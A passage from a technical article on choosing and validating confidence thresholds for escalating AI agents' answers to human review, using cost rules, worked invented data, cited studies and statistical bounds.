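When reviews and errors both have a cost, the best threshold minimizes their total. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal study of this problem to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. In Chow's version, a wrong classification costs 1 and declining to classify costs a fixed fraction $c$. A classifier should decline when its best guess has a probability of $1 - c$ or less of being right.

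For an agent's answer, let $p$ be the probability that it is correct, $C_r$ the cost of a review and $C_e$ the cost of an error. Accepting the answer costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. Escalating it costs $C_r$, if the reviewer always puts errors right. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

$$C_r < (1-p)\,C_e, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses the rule in this form for agents built on language models. The break-even failure rate is $C_r / C_e$. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the break-even rate is 25 per cent, so the team should escalate answers with less than a 75 per cent chance of being correct. If an error costs $50 instead, the break-even rate falls to 10 per cent.

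In the invented data, answers that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 fail 50 per cent of the time, and those between 0.8 and 0.9 fail 20 per cent of the time. With a break-even rate of 25 per cent, the best threshold is 0.8. With a break-even rate of 10 per cent, the answers between 0.8 and 0.9 also need a review, and the best threshold is 0.9. The total costs confirm this:

| Threshold | Total if an error costs $20 | Total if an error costs $50 |
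|---|---:|---:|
| None (accept all) | $4,600 | $11,500 |
| 0.7 | $3,400 | $7,750 |
| 0.8 | **$2,650** | $4,750 |
| 0.9 | $2,900 | **$3,500** |
| Escalate all | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The team doesn't need an exact probability for every answer. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with $c = 0.2$, it makes no difference whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The team only needs the score at which the failure rate crosses the break-even rate, which it can find with a calibration map or by measuring failure rates in narrow bands on either side of the likely threshold.

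### Two ways to put the threshold in the wrong place

Someone who reads the rubric score as a probability would apply the cost rule's 75 per cent directly and escalate answers that score below 0.75. They would then accept the answers between 0.75 and 0.80, about half of which fail. Accepting one of these answers costs $10 on average, while reviewing it costs $5. If half of the 150 answers in that band score 0.75 or more, the mistake adds $375, raising the total from $2,650 to $3,025.

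With an error cost of $50, the same reader would escalate scores below 0.90, which happens to be the best threshold. A team could conclude from this coincidence that its scores are probabilities, and would discover the mistake only when the costs changed.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if every estimated probability is off by the same amount, the expected cost rises with the size of the error in either direction. If the estimates are 10 points too high, an intended threshold of 75 per cent is really 65 per cent, and too few answers reach a reviewer. If they are too low, reviewers receive answers that aren't worth checking.

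Another mistake is to judge a threshold by the average failure rate of the answers it escalates. At a threshold of 0.9, 210 of the 500 escalated answers are failures, or 42 per cent, which is well above the break-even rate of 25 per cent. But the 250 answers between 0.8 and 0.9 cost $1,250 to review and contain only 50 failures, which would have cost $1,000. The average hides this $250 loss because reviewing the lower-scoring answers saves much more than it costs.

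The average failure rate can also make a threshold look acceptable when it is too low. At a threshold of 0.7, only 16.1 per cent of the accepted answers fail, which is below the break-even rate, but half of those between 0.7 and 0.8 fail. Reviewing that band costs $750 and saves $1,500.

The comparison should therefore use the failure rate right at the threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same result from Chow's 1970 paper using a curve of errors against rejections. Under the best rule, the slope of this curve is the failure rate of the next case to be rejected, and it equals the rejection threshold. In the invented data, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 saves 250 reviews and lets through 50 more failures, or 0.2 per review saved. Lowering it again to 0.7 lets through 0.5 more failures per review saved, which is too many if an error costs four times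 as much as a review.

A better ranking doesn't guarantee a lower total penalty if the probabilities near the threshold are wrong. Yu and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In their illustration, a missed warm day carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. A review is therefore worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 1 per cent if the model predicts a safe day, but 33 per cent if it predicts a warm one. No single threshold on the probability of being correct can fit both cases.

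They compared the model's confidence with a trained estimator that used five further kinds of signal. The estimator ranked errors better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it had a cost of 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for a rule based on confidence alone, because it escalated 44 per cent of days instead of 31. Its training data contained only about 100 errors, which is very few for distinguishing a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk. When they repeated the comparison with 12 prediction models, the estimator had the lower cost on six of them, so confidence alone is not always better and the costs need to be compared directly.

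### When reviewers make mistakes

So far, reviewers have caught every failure. If they catch only a share $d$ of the failures they see, and never spoil a correct answer, a review prevents an average loss of $d\,(1-p)\,C_e$. The rule becomes

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{d\,C_e}$$

When a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the break-even failure rate rises from 25 to 31 per cent if the reviewer catches only 80 per cent of failures. The best threshold in the table is still 0.8. If the reviewer catches only 40 per cent, the break-even rate is 62.5 per cent, and answers scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 are no longer worth checking. The best threshold falls to 0.7, with a total cost of $4,420, compared with $4,570 at 0.8. Accepting every answer would cost $4,600, so a better reviewer would then help much more than a better threshold.

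A reviewer who redoes the work from scratch may make errors that have nothing to do with the original answer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* covers this case with a fixed probability $r$ that the result is still wrong after review. Review then pays only if

$$p < 1 - r - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If $r$ is 10 per cent, the team in the example should escalate answers with less than a 65 per cent chance of being correct. If reviews are so expensive or unreliable that the right-hand side is zero or less, no answer is worth escalating.

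Yu and colleagues show that escalation raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the escalated cases. In one of their tests, the predicted break-even reviewer accuracy was 93 per cent, and the measured value lay between 90 and 95 per cent. Even a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time would have lowered accuracy in that test.

The same effect may explain why raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 in Wu and Lim's study lowered the agent's success rate from 95 to 88 per cent, although the agent handed more steps to the larger model. The larger model alone also scored 88 per cent. Jev's decisions were already almost all valid at 0.5, so the larger model had few errors to catch and more chances to make its own. With only 100 tasks, chance could account for part of the drop.

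The cost of a review should include the delay it causes. *Queue & AI* (2026) gives a general model that counts time spent on one draft as a cost to all the other work in the queue, which raises the failure probability at which a review is worthwhile. In the invented data, if a backlog raises the full cost of a review from $5 to $12, the break-even failure probability for a $20 error rises to 60 per cent, and the best threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

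### Costs in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied a cost rule to content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a platform's rules. They trained a small statistical model to estimate the probability that each decision was right. The inputs were the probabilities the language model assigned to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had labelled the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' pay and the cost of an error on the business lost when customers leave, and set the ratio of the two at about 0.64.

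With that ratio, Chow's rule would escalate only decisions with less than a 36 per cent chance of being right. Bachar and colleagues instead tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data, and the best was consistently near 0.5.

Their cost formula explains part of the difference. It penalises every missed error and also rewards every error caught, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. This halves the break-even failure rate to 32 per cent, so the best threshold would be 0.68 if the probabilities were calibrated. They may not have been calibrated for the real workload, because the researchers had removed many correct decisions from the training data to balance it.

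Double counting also makes the savings look larger. For GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts, the reported cost was $127 without escalation and $38 with 148 escalations. The test set contained 150 errors, so each error cost about $0.85 and each review about $0.54. The reported $38 then implies that reviewers caught about 100 of the errors. The reviews cost about $80 and the 50 missed errors about $42, for a total of about $122. The saving is about 4 per cent instead of 70.

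The statistical model still chose which decisions to escalate much better than the simpler confidence measures did. The cheapest of those measures escalated 331 decisions at a reported cost of $132, or about $219 without the double counting, which is far more than accepting every decision would have cost. When a review costs 64 per cent as much as an error, even a good ranking can save little. About two-thirds of the 148 decisions the model escalated were wrong, only just above the 64 per cent needed to break even. Those closest to the threshold were probably wrong less often than 64 per cent of the time, so a lower threshold might have saved more.

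### Leaving the threshold to the model

A team can also let the agent decide when to escalate, but then the model's own tendencies set the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these tendencies in eight models. Each model made yes/no predictions about real cases, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included a simple prediction rule and its accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a high credit score had been approved. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person.

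The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. They defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half of the time. Turning the cost rule round gives the price of an error that would justify each threshold:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
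| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

A threshold above 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts in this test didn't mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unknowingly start to treat errors as about a fifth as costly. Most of the eight are small or older models, so the figures are weak evidence about current flagship models.

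Telling a model how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating did not always help much. When told in the prompt that a wrong answer was four times as bad, GPT-5-mini made the better choice by that measure in 75.8 per cent of cases, up from 64.7, while Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent. With more reasoning as well, the two models reached 87.1 and 78.8 per cent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt and calculated the expected cost. It made almost every choice correctly, including on a kind of task that wasn't in the training data. When they removed the accuracy from the prompt, the share of correct choices fell to about 84 per cent overall, and to between 48 and 68 per cent when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still calculated correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually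 between 75 and 85 per cent.

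## What test shows that a threshold catches the failures that matter?

A review budget or a cost rule tells a team where to put a threshold. Neither tells it whether the answers below that threshold include the failures it most wants to stop. To find out, the team has to test the threshold on answers whose correctness it knows:

1. Name the failures and decide how severe each kind is.
2. Label answers by a check that uses neither the rubric nor its judge.
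3. Include answers from both sides of the threshold.
4. Fix the threshold.
5. Measure the results on fresh cases.

The team then has to compare the results with those of random escalation, because any threshold that sends a quarter of the answers to reviewers will catch some failures by luck.

### Naming the failures

For the agent that compares subscription plans, a severe failure might be recommending a plan over the customer's budget, and a minor one might be giving an out-of-date link. The team should write these definitions before it looks at any scores. Otherwise it may be tempted to decide that a high-scoring failure wasn't a failure.

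The definition of a failure can determine which of two systems does better. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested software that looks for made-up references in scientific papers. Their own tool, bibtex-updater, looks references up in databases. Another system ran bibtex-updater first and passed the references it couldn't settle to a language model. The combined system did better if a real paper cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference, counted as a false reference. If flagging such a citation counted as a false alarm, bibtex-updater did better on its own.

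### Labels from an independent check

Labeling answers by applying the rubric again, however carefully, repeats the rubric's omissions, so the test can't reveal them. An expert who works out the right plan from the price lists gives a better label, as does running the code, although code tests can be faulty too. The expert shouldn't see the rubric score, and should label the answer as the agent delivered it, before any reviewer corrects it.

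Severe failures are often too rare to collect in useful numbers, so a team may have to plant some. Kim and colleagues made most of their false references by altering genuine ones, so they knew the right label for each. Planted errors can differ from natural ones, though. The false references they collected from published papers usually had several faults at once, but the planted ones rarely did. A team that plants errors should therefore report results for planted and natural failures separately.

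### Labels on both sides of the threshold

In daily use, reviewers check only the escalated answers, so the team has no labels showing which accepted answers were wrong.

Reviewers can't tell from the escalated answers alone what share of failures a threshold catches. With a threshold of 0.8 in the invented data, they would find 160 failures among the 250 escalated answers. If the 750 accepted answers contained no failures, the threshold would have caught every failure. If they contained 70, it would have caught about 70 per cent, and if they contained 320, only a third.

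Customer complaints reveal only some of the errors in accepted answers. A customer will notice a broken link but may never learn that another plan was cheaper. The team therefore has to pick some accepted answers at random and label them as carefully as the escalated ones.

It doesn't have to label the same share of each group. Failures are more common among low scores, so a team may want more labels there, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose it labels half of the 250 escalated answers and a fifth of the 750 accepted ones. If the sample matches the full data, the team finds 80 failures among 125 escalated answers and 14 among 150 accepted answers. Without weights, the threshold seems to catch 80 of 94 failures, or 85 per cent. But each escalated answer in the sample stands for two answers, and each accepted one stands for five. The correct estimate is

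$$\frac{80 \times 2}{80 \times 2 + 14 \times 5} = \frac{160}{230} \approx 70\%$$

The unweighted sample also overstates the agent's error rate, at 34 per cent instead of the true 23 per cent. The weight of a labelled answer is 1 divided by its chance of being picked. Weighting can't correct a sample drawn only from escalated answers, because no weight can make it represent answers that had no chance of being picked.

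### A fixed threshold and fresh cases

If a team sets its threshold just above the highest-scoring failure in a labelled sample, the threshold catches every failure in that sample, even if the scores are random numbers. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one also makes the threshold look better than it is, though to a lesser degree.

The team should therefore settle the threshold, the rubric, the judge and the judge's instructions, and then measure the results on answers that played no part in those choices. These answers shouldn't be near-copies of earlier cases either. In one of HALLMARK's held-back test sets, 109 of the 244 false references are altered versions of papers that appear as genuine references in the public data, so someone who tuned a checker on that data would already have used those papers. Kim and colleagues also developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's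 list of error types, so they treat its results as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking.

### Four numbers to report

At a threshold of 0.8, the invented data give these results:

- **Workload**, the share of all answers that the threshold escalates: 250 of 1,000, or 25 per cent.
- **Failure recall**, the share of all failures that it escalates: 160 of 230, or 69.6 per cent.
- **Accepted failure rate**, the share of accepted answers that are failures: 70 of 750, or 9.3 per cent.
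- **Share of escalations that were failures**, also called precision: 160 of 250, or 64 per cent.

A team needs all four measures, because it can make any one of them look good while the others get worse. Escalating everything gives a failure recall of 100 per cent, and escalating only one, obviously wrong answer gives a precision of 100 per cent.

Precision also depends heavily on how common failures are. In HALLMARK's main set, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6 per cent of the false references and 15.4 per cent of the genuine ones. More than half of the references in that set are false, so about 87 per cent of its flags were right. Kim and colleagues consider 2 per cent a realistic share of false references for papers submitted to a conference. They calculate that only 10.7 per cent of the model's flags would be right at that rate. A team that tests a threshold on a set where failures are much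 more common than in actual use will therefore greatly underestimate the number of wasted reviews.

Failure recall counts every failure that reaches a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer repairs it. In Wu, Huang and colleagues' *HAS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of people and agents working together, human participation rescued at most 65.4 per cent of the tasks the agent had failed when working alone.

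### Ten severe failures

A threshold with 70 per cent recall across all failures can have much lower recall for the ones that matter most. Suppose ten of the 230 failures in the invented data are severe, and six of them scored above 0.9, one between 0.8 and 0.9, one between 0.7 and 0.8, and two below 0.7. This pattern is plausible when an answer is polished and complete apart from one disastrous error, as in the consulting memos that used the placeholder fuel price.

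The table compares each threshold with random escalation of the same number of answers:

| Threshold | Answers escalated | Failures caught | Expected at random | Severe failures caught | Expected at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 100 | 85 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 160 | 57.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 210 | 115 | 4 | 5 |

A threshold of 0.8 escalates a quarter of the answers and catches almost three times as many failures as random escalation would. But it catches only three of the ten severe failures, and a random quarter of the answers would include at least three of them nearly half the time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 doubles the number of reviews but catches only one more severe failure, for a total of four. Escalating that many answers at random would catch five on average.

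The AUROC shows the same contrast, at 0.86 for separating correct answers from all failures but only 0.55 for separating them from severe ones. The 220 other failures largely determine the overall figure, so the team has to calculate recall separately for each level of severity. It should also report the number of cases behind each recall figure, since with only ten severe failures, catching one more or one fewer changes recall by 10 percentage points.

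### Random escalation and a simple rule

Escalating cases at random catches, on average, the same share of failures as the share of cases escalated (the workload). A failure recall of 70 per cent is therefore far better than chance if the workload is 25 per cent, but no better than chance if it is 70 per cent. In HALLMARK, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91.1 per cent of the false references, the second-highest share among the language models that worked without search tools, but it also flagged 70.2 per cent of the genuine ones. If 2 per cent of references were false, it would flag about 71 per cent of all references, and flagging the same number at random would catch about 71 per cent of the false ones.

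Random escalation is easy to beat, so the team should also compare the threshold with a rule that needs no judge. Suppose the severe failures in the invented data all involve recommendations to spend more than $10,000, and 200 of the 1,000 answers do so. Escalating those 200 answers would catch all ten severe failures, while the threshold of 0.8 catches three and requires 50 more reviews. If the rule did no better than chance on the other failures, it would catch only about 54 failures in total, compared with 160 for the threshold. The team could then use the rule for severe failures and the score for the rest.

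Such a rule has to pass the same test as the threshold. If the team thought of the rule while looking at these ten failures, they need new severe failures to show that it works.

### When abstaining doesn't help

The checkers in HALLMARK can decline to decide, which in practice sends the reference to a person. Of 1,119 references in the main set, bibtex-updater declined to decide on 154. Kim and colleagues compared its results on all the references, where they counted each undecided one as "genuine", with its results on the 965 that it decided:

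| bibtex-updater | Genuine references wrongly flagged | False references caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 1,119 references | 5.1% | 82.0% |
| The 965 it decided | 5.6% | 99.2% |

A test of escalation has to state what would happen to the same cases without it. Abstaining did not reduce false accusations compared with counting undecided references as "genuine", and Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool's low rate of false accusations comes from cautious matching rather than from abstaining. But that comparison couldn't have shown a reduction, because a reference counted as genuine can't be a false accusation. Leaving out the undecided references only makes the false accusations a larger share of the rest. If the tool had instead flagged everything it couldn't confirm, it would have wrongly flagged 14.0 per cent of the genuine references. Compared with that alternative, the abstentions prevent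 most of the false accusations.

The abstentions were very useful for missed references. Nearly all of the false references counted as missed in the first row were among the 154 undecided ones, so a person checking those could have caught them. A conference worried about false accusations and one worried about made-up references would draw opposite conclusions from the same table.

The language models in the study also gave a probability that each reference was false. Kim and colleagues set aside the tenth of the references for which this probability was closest to 50 per cent and measured the false accusations among the rest:

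| Model | Genuine references wrongly flagged | After setting aside the least certain tenth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 69.9% |

Setting aside a random tenth would leave each rate unchanged on average. By this measure, escalation helped the two Claude models and was little better than random for the other three.

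### When a model checks its own answer

A signal that finds failures on one kind of question can be much weaker on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested self-verification, in which a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct. It used five small models that anyone can download, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

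Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Phalod then ranked the answers in two ways: by the probability that this method gave the chosen option, and by the probability the model gave to "True" when a second prompt asked whether the answer was correct. For Qwen-7B, the strongest of the five, escalating the least confident fifth of the answers had these effects:

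| Question set | Error rate, all answers | Accepted, ranked by option probability | Accepted, ranked by self-verification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.8% | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 47.1% | 44.4% | 39.5% |

These rates imply that self-verification caught about 46 per cent of the failures on ARC-Challenge and 33 per cent on TruthfulQA. Ranking by option probability caught about 26 and 25 per cent, and random escalation would have caught 20 per cent on either set. Self-verification's lead over option probability was much smaller on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge.

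For some models, self-verification was worse than chance. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's self-verification had an AUROC of 0.363, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Escalating the least confident answers would then usually catch fewer failures than escalating the same number at random. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how well current flagship models check themselves.

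Self-verification looked less useful when compared with a method that takes less compute. This method chose the option with the highest total log-probability, rather than the highest average, and took its confidence from the same calculation, without a second prompt. With a fifth of Qwen-7B's answers escalated, it left an error rate of 23.5 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 37.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, both lower than with self-verification.

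The comparison isn't quite even, because the method that uses less compute can choose different answers. On ARC-Challenge, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than self-verification did (AUROC of 0.753 against 0.886), so its lower error rate probably comes from choosing better answers. When Phalod escalated half of the answers on that set, self-verification left fewer errors (12.1 per cent against 14.8). A team that tested self-verification only against random escalation would have missed the possibility that a better way of answering might reduce errors more than a second check.

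### When another model supplies the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so teams often ask a strong model to decide which answers are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), show how its mistakes distort the results. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the chance that the model recognises a correct answer as correct (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ the chance that it recognises a wrong answer as wrong (its specificity). The share of answers that the model labels correct, $\hat p$, then has the expected value

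$$E[\hat p] = \theta + (1-q_0+1-q_1)\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_0+1-q_1} - \theta\right)$$

In their example, $q_0$ is 0.7 and $q_1$ is 0.9, which reduces the formula to $\theta + 0.4\,(0.75 - \theta)$. The model's labels make an agent look better than it is if fewer than 75 per cent of its answers are correct, and worse if more than 75 per cent are.

This kind of error can do little harm to an agent's overall score and still ruin the test of a threshold. If a model with these error rates labelled all the invented answers, the expected results at a threshold of 0.8 would be:

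| Measure | True value | With the model's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers, overall | 77.0% | 76.2% |
| Failure recall | 69.6% | 50.8% |
| Accepted failure rate | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Escalations that were failures | 64.0% | 48.4% |

The model's labels give almost the right overall share of correct answers because that share happens to be close to 75 per cent. But the share is 90.7 per cent among accepted answers and 36 per cent among escalated ones, so the labels overstate failures in the accepted group and understate them in the escalated group, which makes the threshold look worse than it is.

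The threshold can also look better than it is if the labelling model misses the same polished errors as the rubric's judge. Suppose the model misses half of the 70 accepted failures but labels every other answer correctly. Measured failure recall then rises to 82 per cent, and the measured accepted failure rate falls to 4.7 per cent. These labelling errors are more dangerous because they hide failures that the threshold let through.

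Lee and colleagues correct the bias with a set of answers that people have also labelled. From these the team estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$, and then calculates

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

The model labels 84.4 per cent of the accepted answers in the table as correct. The formula gives $(0.844 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0.907$, which is the true share of accepted answers that are correct.

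The correction still works if the share of correct answers differs between the human-labelled set and the test, but it assumes that the model's error rates are the same in both. That assumption fails if accepted failures are harder to recognise than escalated ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups in which they may differ, such as short and long responses. A team testing a threshold can do the same for accepted and escalated answers, which still requires human labels for some accepted answers.

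With a fixed number of human labels, adding model-made labels and correcting for their errors gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if the model is accurate enough. None of the judge models that Lee and colleagues evaluated on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was yet accurate enough.

### Two hospital scores

Hospitals also use point scores with thresholds, and they record what happens to patients above and below the threshold. The National Early Warning Score adds points for six measurements, including pulse and temperature, and a patient who scores 5 or more should get an urgent review. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) examined 258,678 daily scores from an English hospital. For 580 of those scores, the patient died or unexpectedly went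 to intensive care within 24 hours.

The threshold flagged 5.3 per cent of the scores and caught 268 of the 580 events, or 46 per cent. Flagging the same share of scores at random would have caught about 31. Also flagging patients with 3 points on any one measurement would have added 8,040 alerts and caught only 20 more events.

Recall also varied by illness. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) found that a score of 5 or more had flagged 34 of 41 patients with sepsis, but only 6 of 19 with internal bleeding and 2 of 15 with acute coronary syndrome.

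Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that predicts sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of them with sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's threshold, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were right. These figures imply alerts for about 18 per cent of stays, so the same number of random alerts would have caught about 18 per cent of cases. The researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which relied on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate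 than claimed*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the sepsis model at four health systems, with the model tuned locally at each. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but the threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100.

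## How many labelled cases does it take to trust a threshold?

A team needs at least 59 labelled accepted answers, none of them failures, to show that at most 5 per cent of accepted answers fail. If it finds failures, it needs more labels, and it may need thousands if the true failure rate is close to 5 per cent.

### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose a team labels 50 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no failures. The true accepted failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 5.8 per cent, a sample of 50 would contain no failures 5 per cent of the time, and at any higher rate this would happen even less often. Statisticians call 5.8 per cent the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. For $n$ answers without a failure, the bound is

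$$R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which gives 3.0 per cent for 100 answers and 1.0 per cent for 300.

If the sample contains $w$ failures, the bound is the rate $R$ at which a sample of $n$ answers would have $w$ failures or fewer exactly 5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{w} \binom{n}{k} R^k (1-R)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

This is the exact binomial (or Clopper–Pearson) bound. Nine failures in 100 answers give an upper bound of about 15 per cent. The two-sided 95 per cent interval, which also limits how low the rate could be, runs from about 4 to 16 per cent.

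Solving the equation for $n$ gives the smallest sample that supports a given ceiling on the failure rate:

| Failures found | Labels for a 10% ceiling | Labels for a 5% ceiling | Labels for a 1% ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These numbers are counts of accepted answers only. The team also has to fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps labelling until the bound looks good, it is more likely to stop when the results look better than they should by chance.

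In the invented data, the failure rate among accepted answers was below 10 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and below 5 per cent at 0.9. If we treat the 1,000 answers as a random sample of the agent's work, the true rate could still exceed the ceiling at either threshold. At 0.8, 70 failures among 750 accepted answers give an upper bound of 11.3 per cent on the failure rate. At 0.9, 20 failures among 500 give 5.8 per cent. With the same measured rates, the team would need more than 5,000 labelled accepted answers to bring the upper bound below 10 per cent at 0.8, and more than 1,000 to bring it below 5 per cent at 0.9.

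The precision of a failure recall estimate depends on the number of failures in the sample. The threshold of 0.8 caught three of the ten severe failures, so the 95 per cent interval for its recall of severe failures runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even if it had caught all ten, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound would be only 74 per cent. To show a recall of at least 90 per cent with the same one-sided confidence, the team would need at least 29 severe failures, even if the threshold caught every one.

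### Picking the best of many thresholds

A 95 per cent bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being lower than the true rate. If a team computed 20 such bounds from independent samples, the chance that at least one was too low could be as high as 64 per cent. The chance is smaller for 20 thresholds on one score, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, but it is still more than 5 per cent. A team that picks the threshold with the best result is likely to pick one whose result is partly due to luck.

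One remedy is to compute the bound on fresh cases. If the team can't get any, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each is tested at 0.25 per cent, and a 5 per cent ceiling on the failure rate requires 117 labelled answers without a failure instead of 59. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the need for these extra answers.

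### Testing in a fixed order

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, combined the binomial bound with a fixed order of testing. Their judges decide which of two answers people would prefer, and a failure is a verdict that differs from the human label, which is the majority's choice where several people judged the pair. The method has four steps:

1. Obtain a confidence for each verdict. The researchers prompt the judge several times, usually five, and each time show it a different set of example preferences, as if it were a different annotator. They average the probabilities it gives to each verdict and take the higher average as its confidence.
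2. Label a sample of cases. For each threshold, count the verdicts it would accept and the failures among them, and compute the upper bound.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and work down. Stop at the first one whose bound is above the ceiling, and use the last one that passed.
4. Accept new verdicts at or above that threshold and escalate the others to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If even the strongest judge isn't confident enough, give no verdict.

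The guarantee has two error levels. The ceiling $\alpha$ is the share of accepted verdicts that may be wrong. The other level, $\delta$, is the chance that an unlucky sample leads the team to a threshold that breaks the ceiling. With $\hat\lambda$ for the chosen threshold,

$$P\big(\text{verdict matches people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \hat\lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of the labelled sample.

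The fixed order makes the Bonferroni correction unnecessary. The method can't choose or move past the first threshold whose true failure rate is above the ceiling unless that threshold passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The chance of choosing any bad threshold is therefore also at most $\delta$, however many thresholds come later.

In the invented data, a team with a 10 per cent ceiling and a $\delta$ of 5 per cent would start at a threshold of 0.9. The bound there is 5.8 per cent, so the threshold passes. At 0.8 the bound is 11.3 per cent, so the team stops and uses 0.9, which accepts 500 answers. If the team had looked only at the measured rate at 0.8, which is 9.3 per cent, it would have used that threshold and accepted 750.

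Jung and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the accuracy of their judges is now history. The comparison with thresholds chosen from the measured rate alone is still useful. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random splits, using 500 labelled cases and a $\delta$ of 10 per cent:

| Data and target agreement | Threshold chosen by | Runs that met the target | Coverage |
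|---|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries, 90% | Measured rate (GPT-4 only) | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Summaries, 90% | Bound and fixed order (three judges) | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Measured rate (GPT-4 only) | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Bound and fixed order (three judges) | 91.0% | 63.2% |

With GPT-4, choosing the threshold by the measured rate missed the target about half the time, as one would expect when aiming exactly at the limit. Using the bound reduced coverage only slightly here, although using three judges instead of one also affects that comparison.

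A run that misses the target may miss it only slightly. In *Trust or Escalate*, agreement on the summaries averaged 90.9 per cent across 1,000 runs, and the worst run had 88.6 per cent. The cases without a verdict also tended to be hard for people. In a sample of the chatbot comparisons, an average of 81.5 per cent of annotators agreed with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2 per cent on the rest.

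### A guarantee that holds only on average

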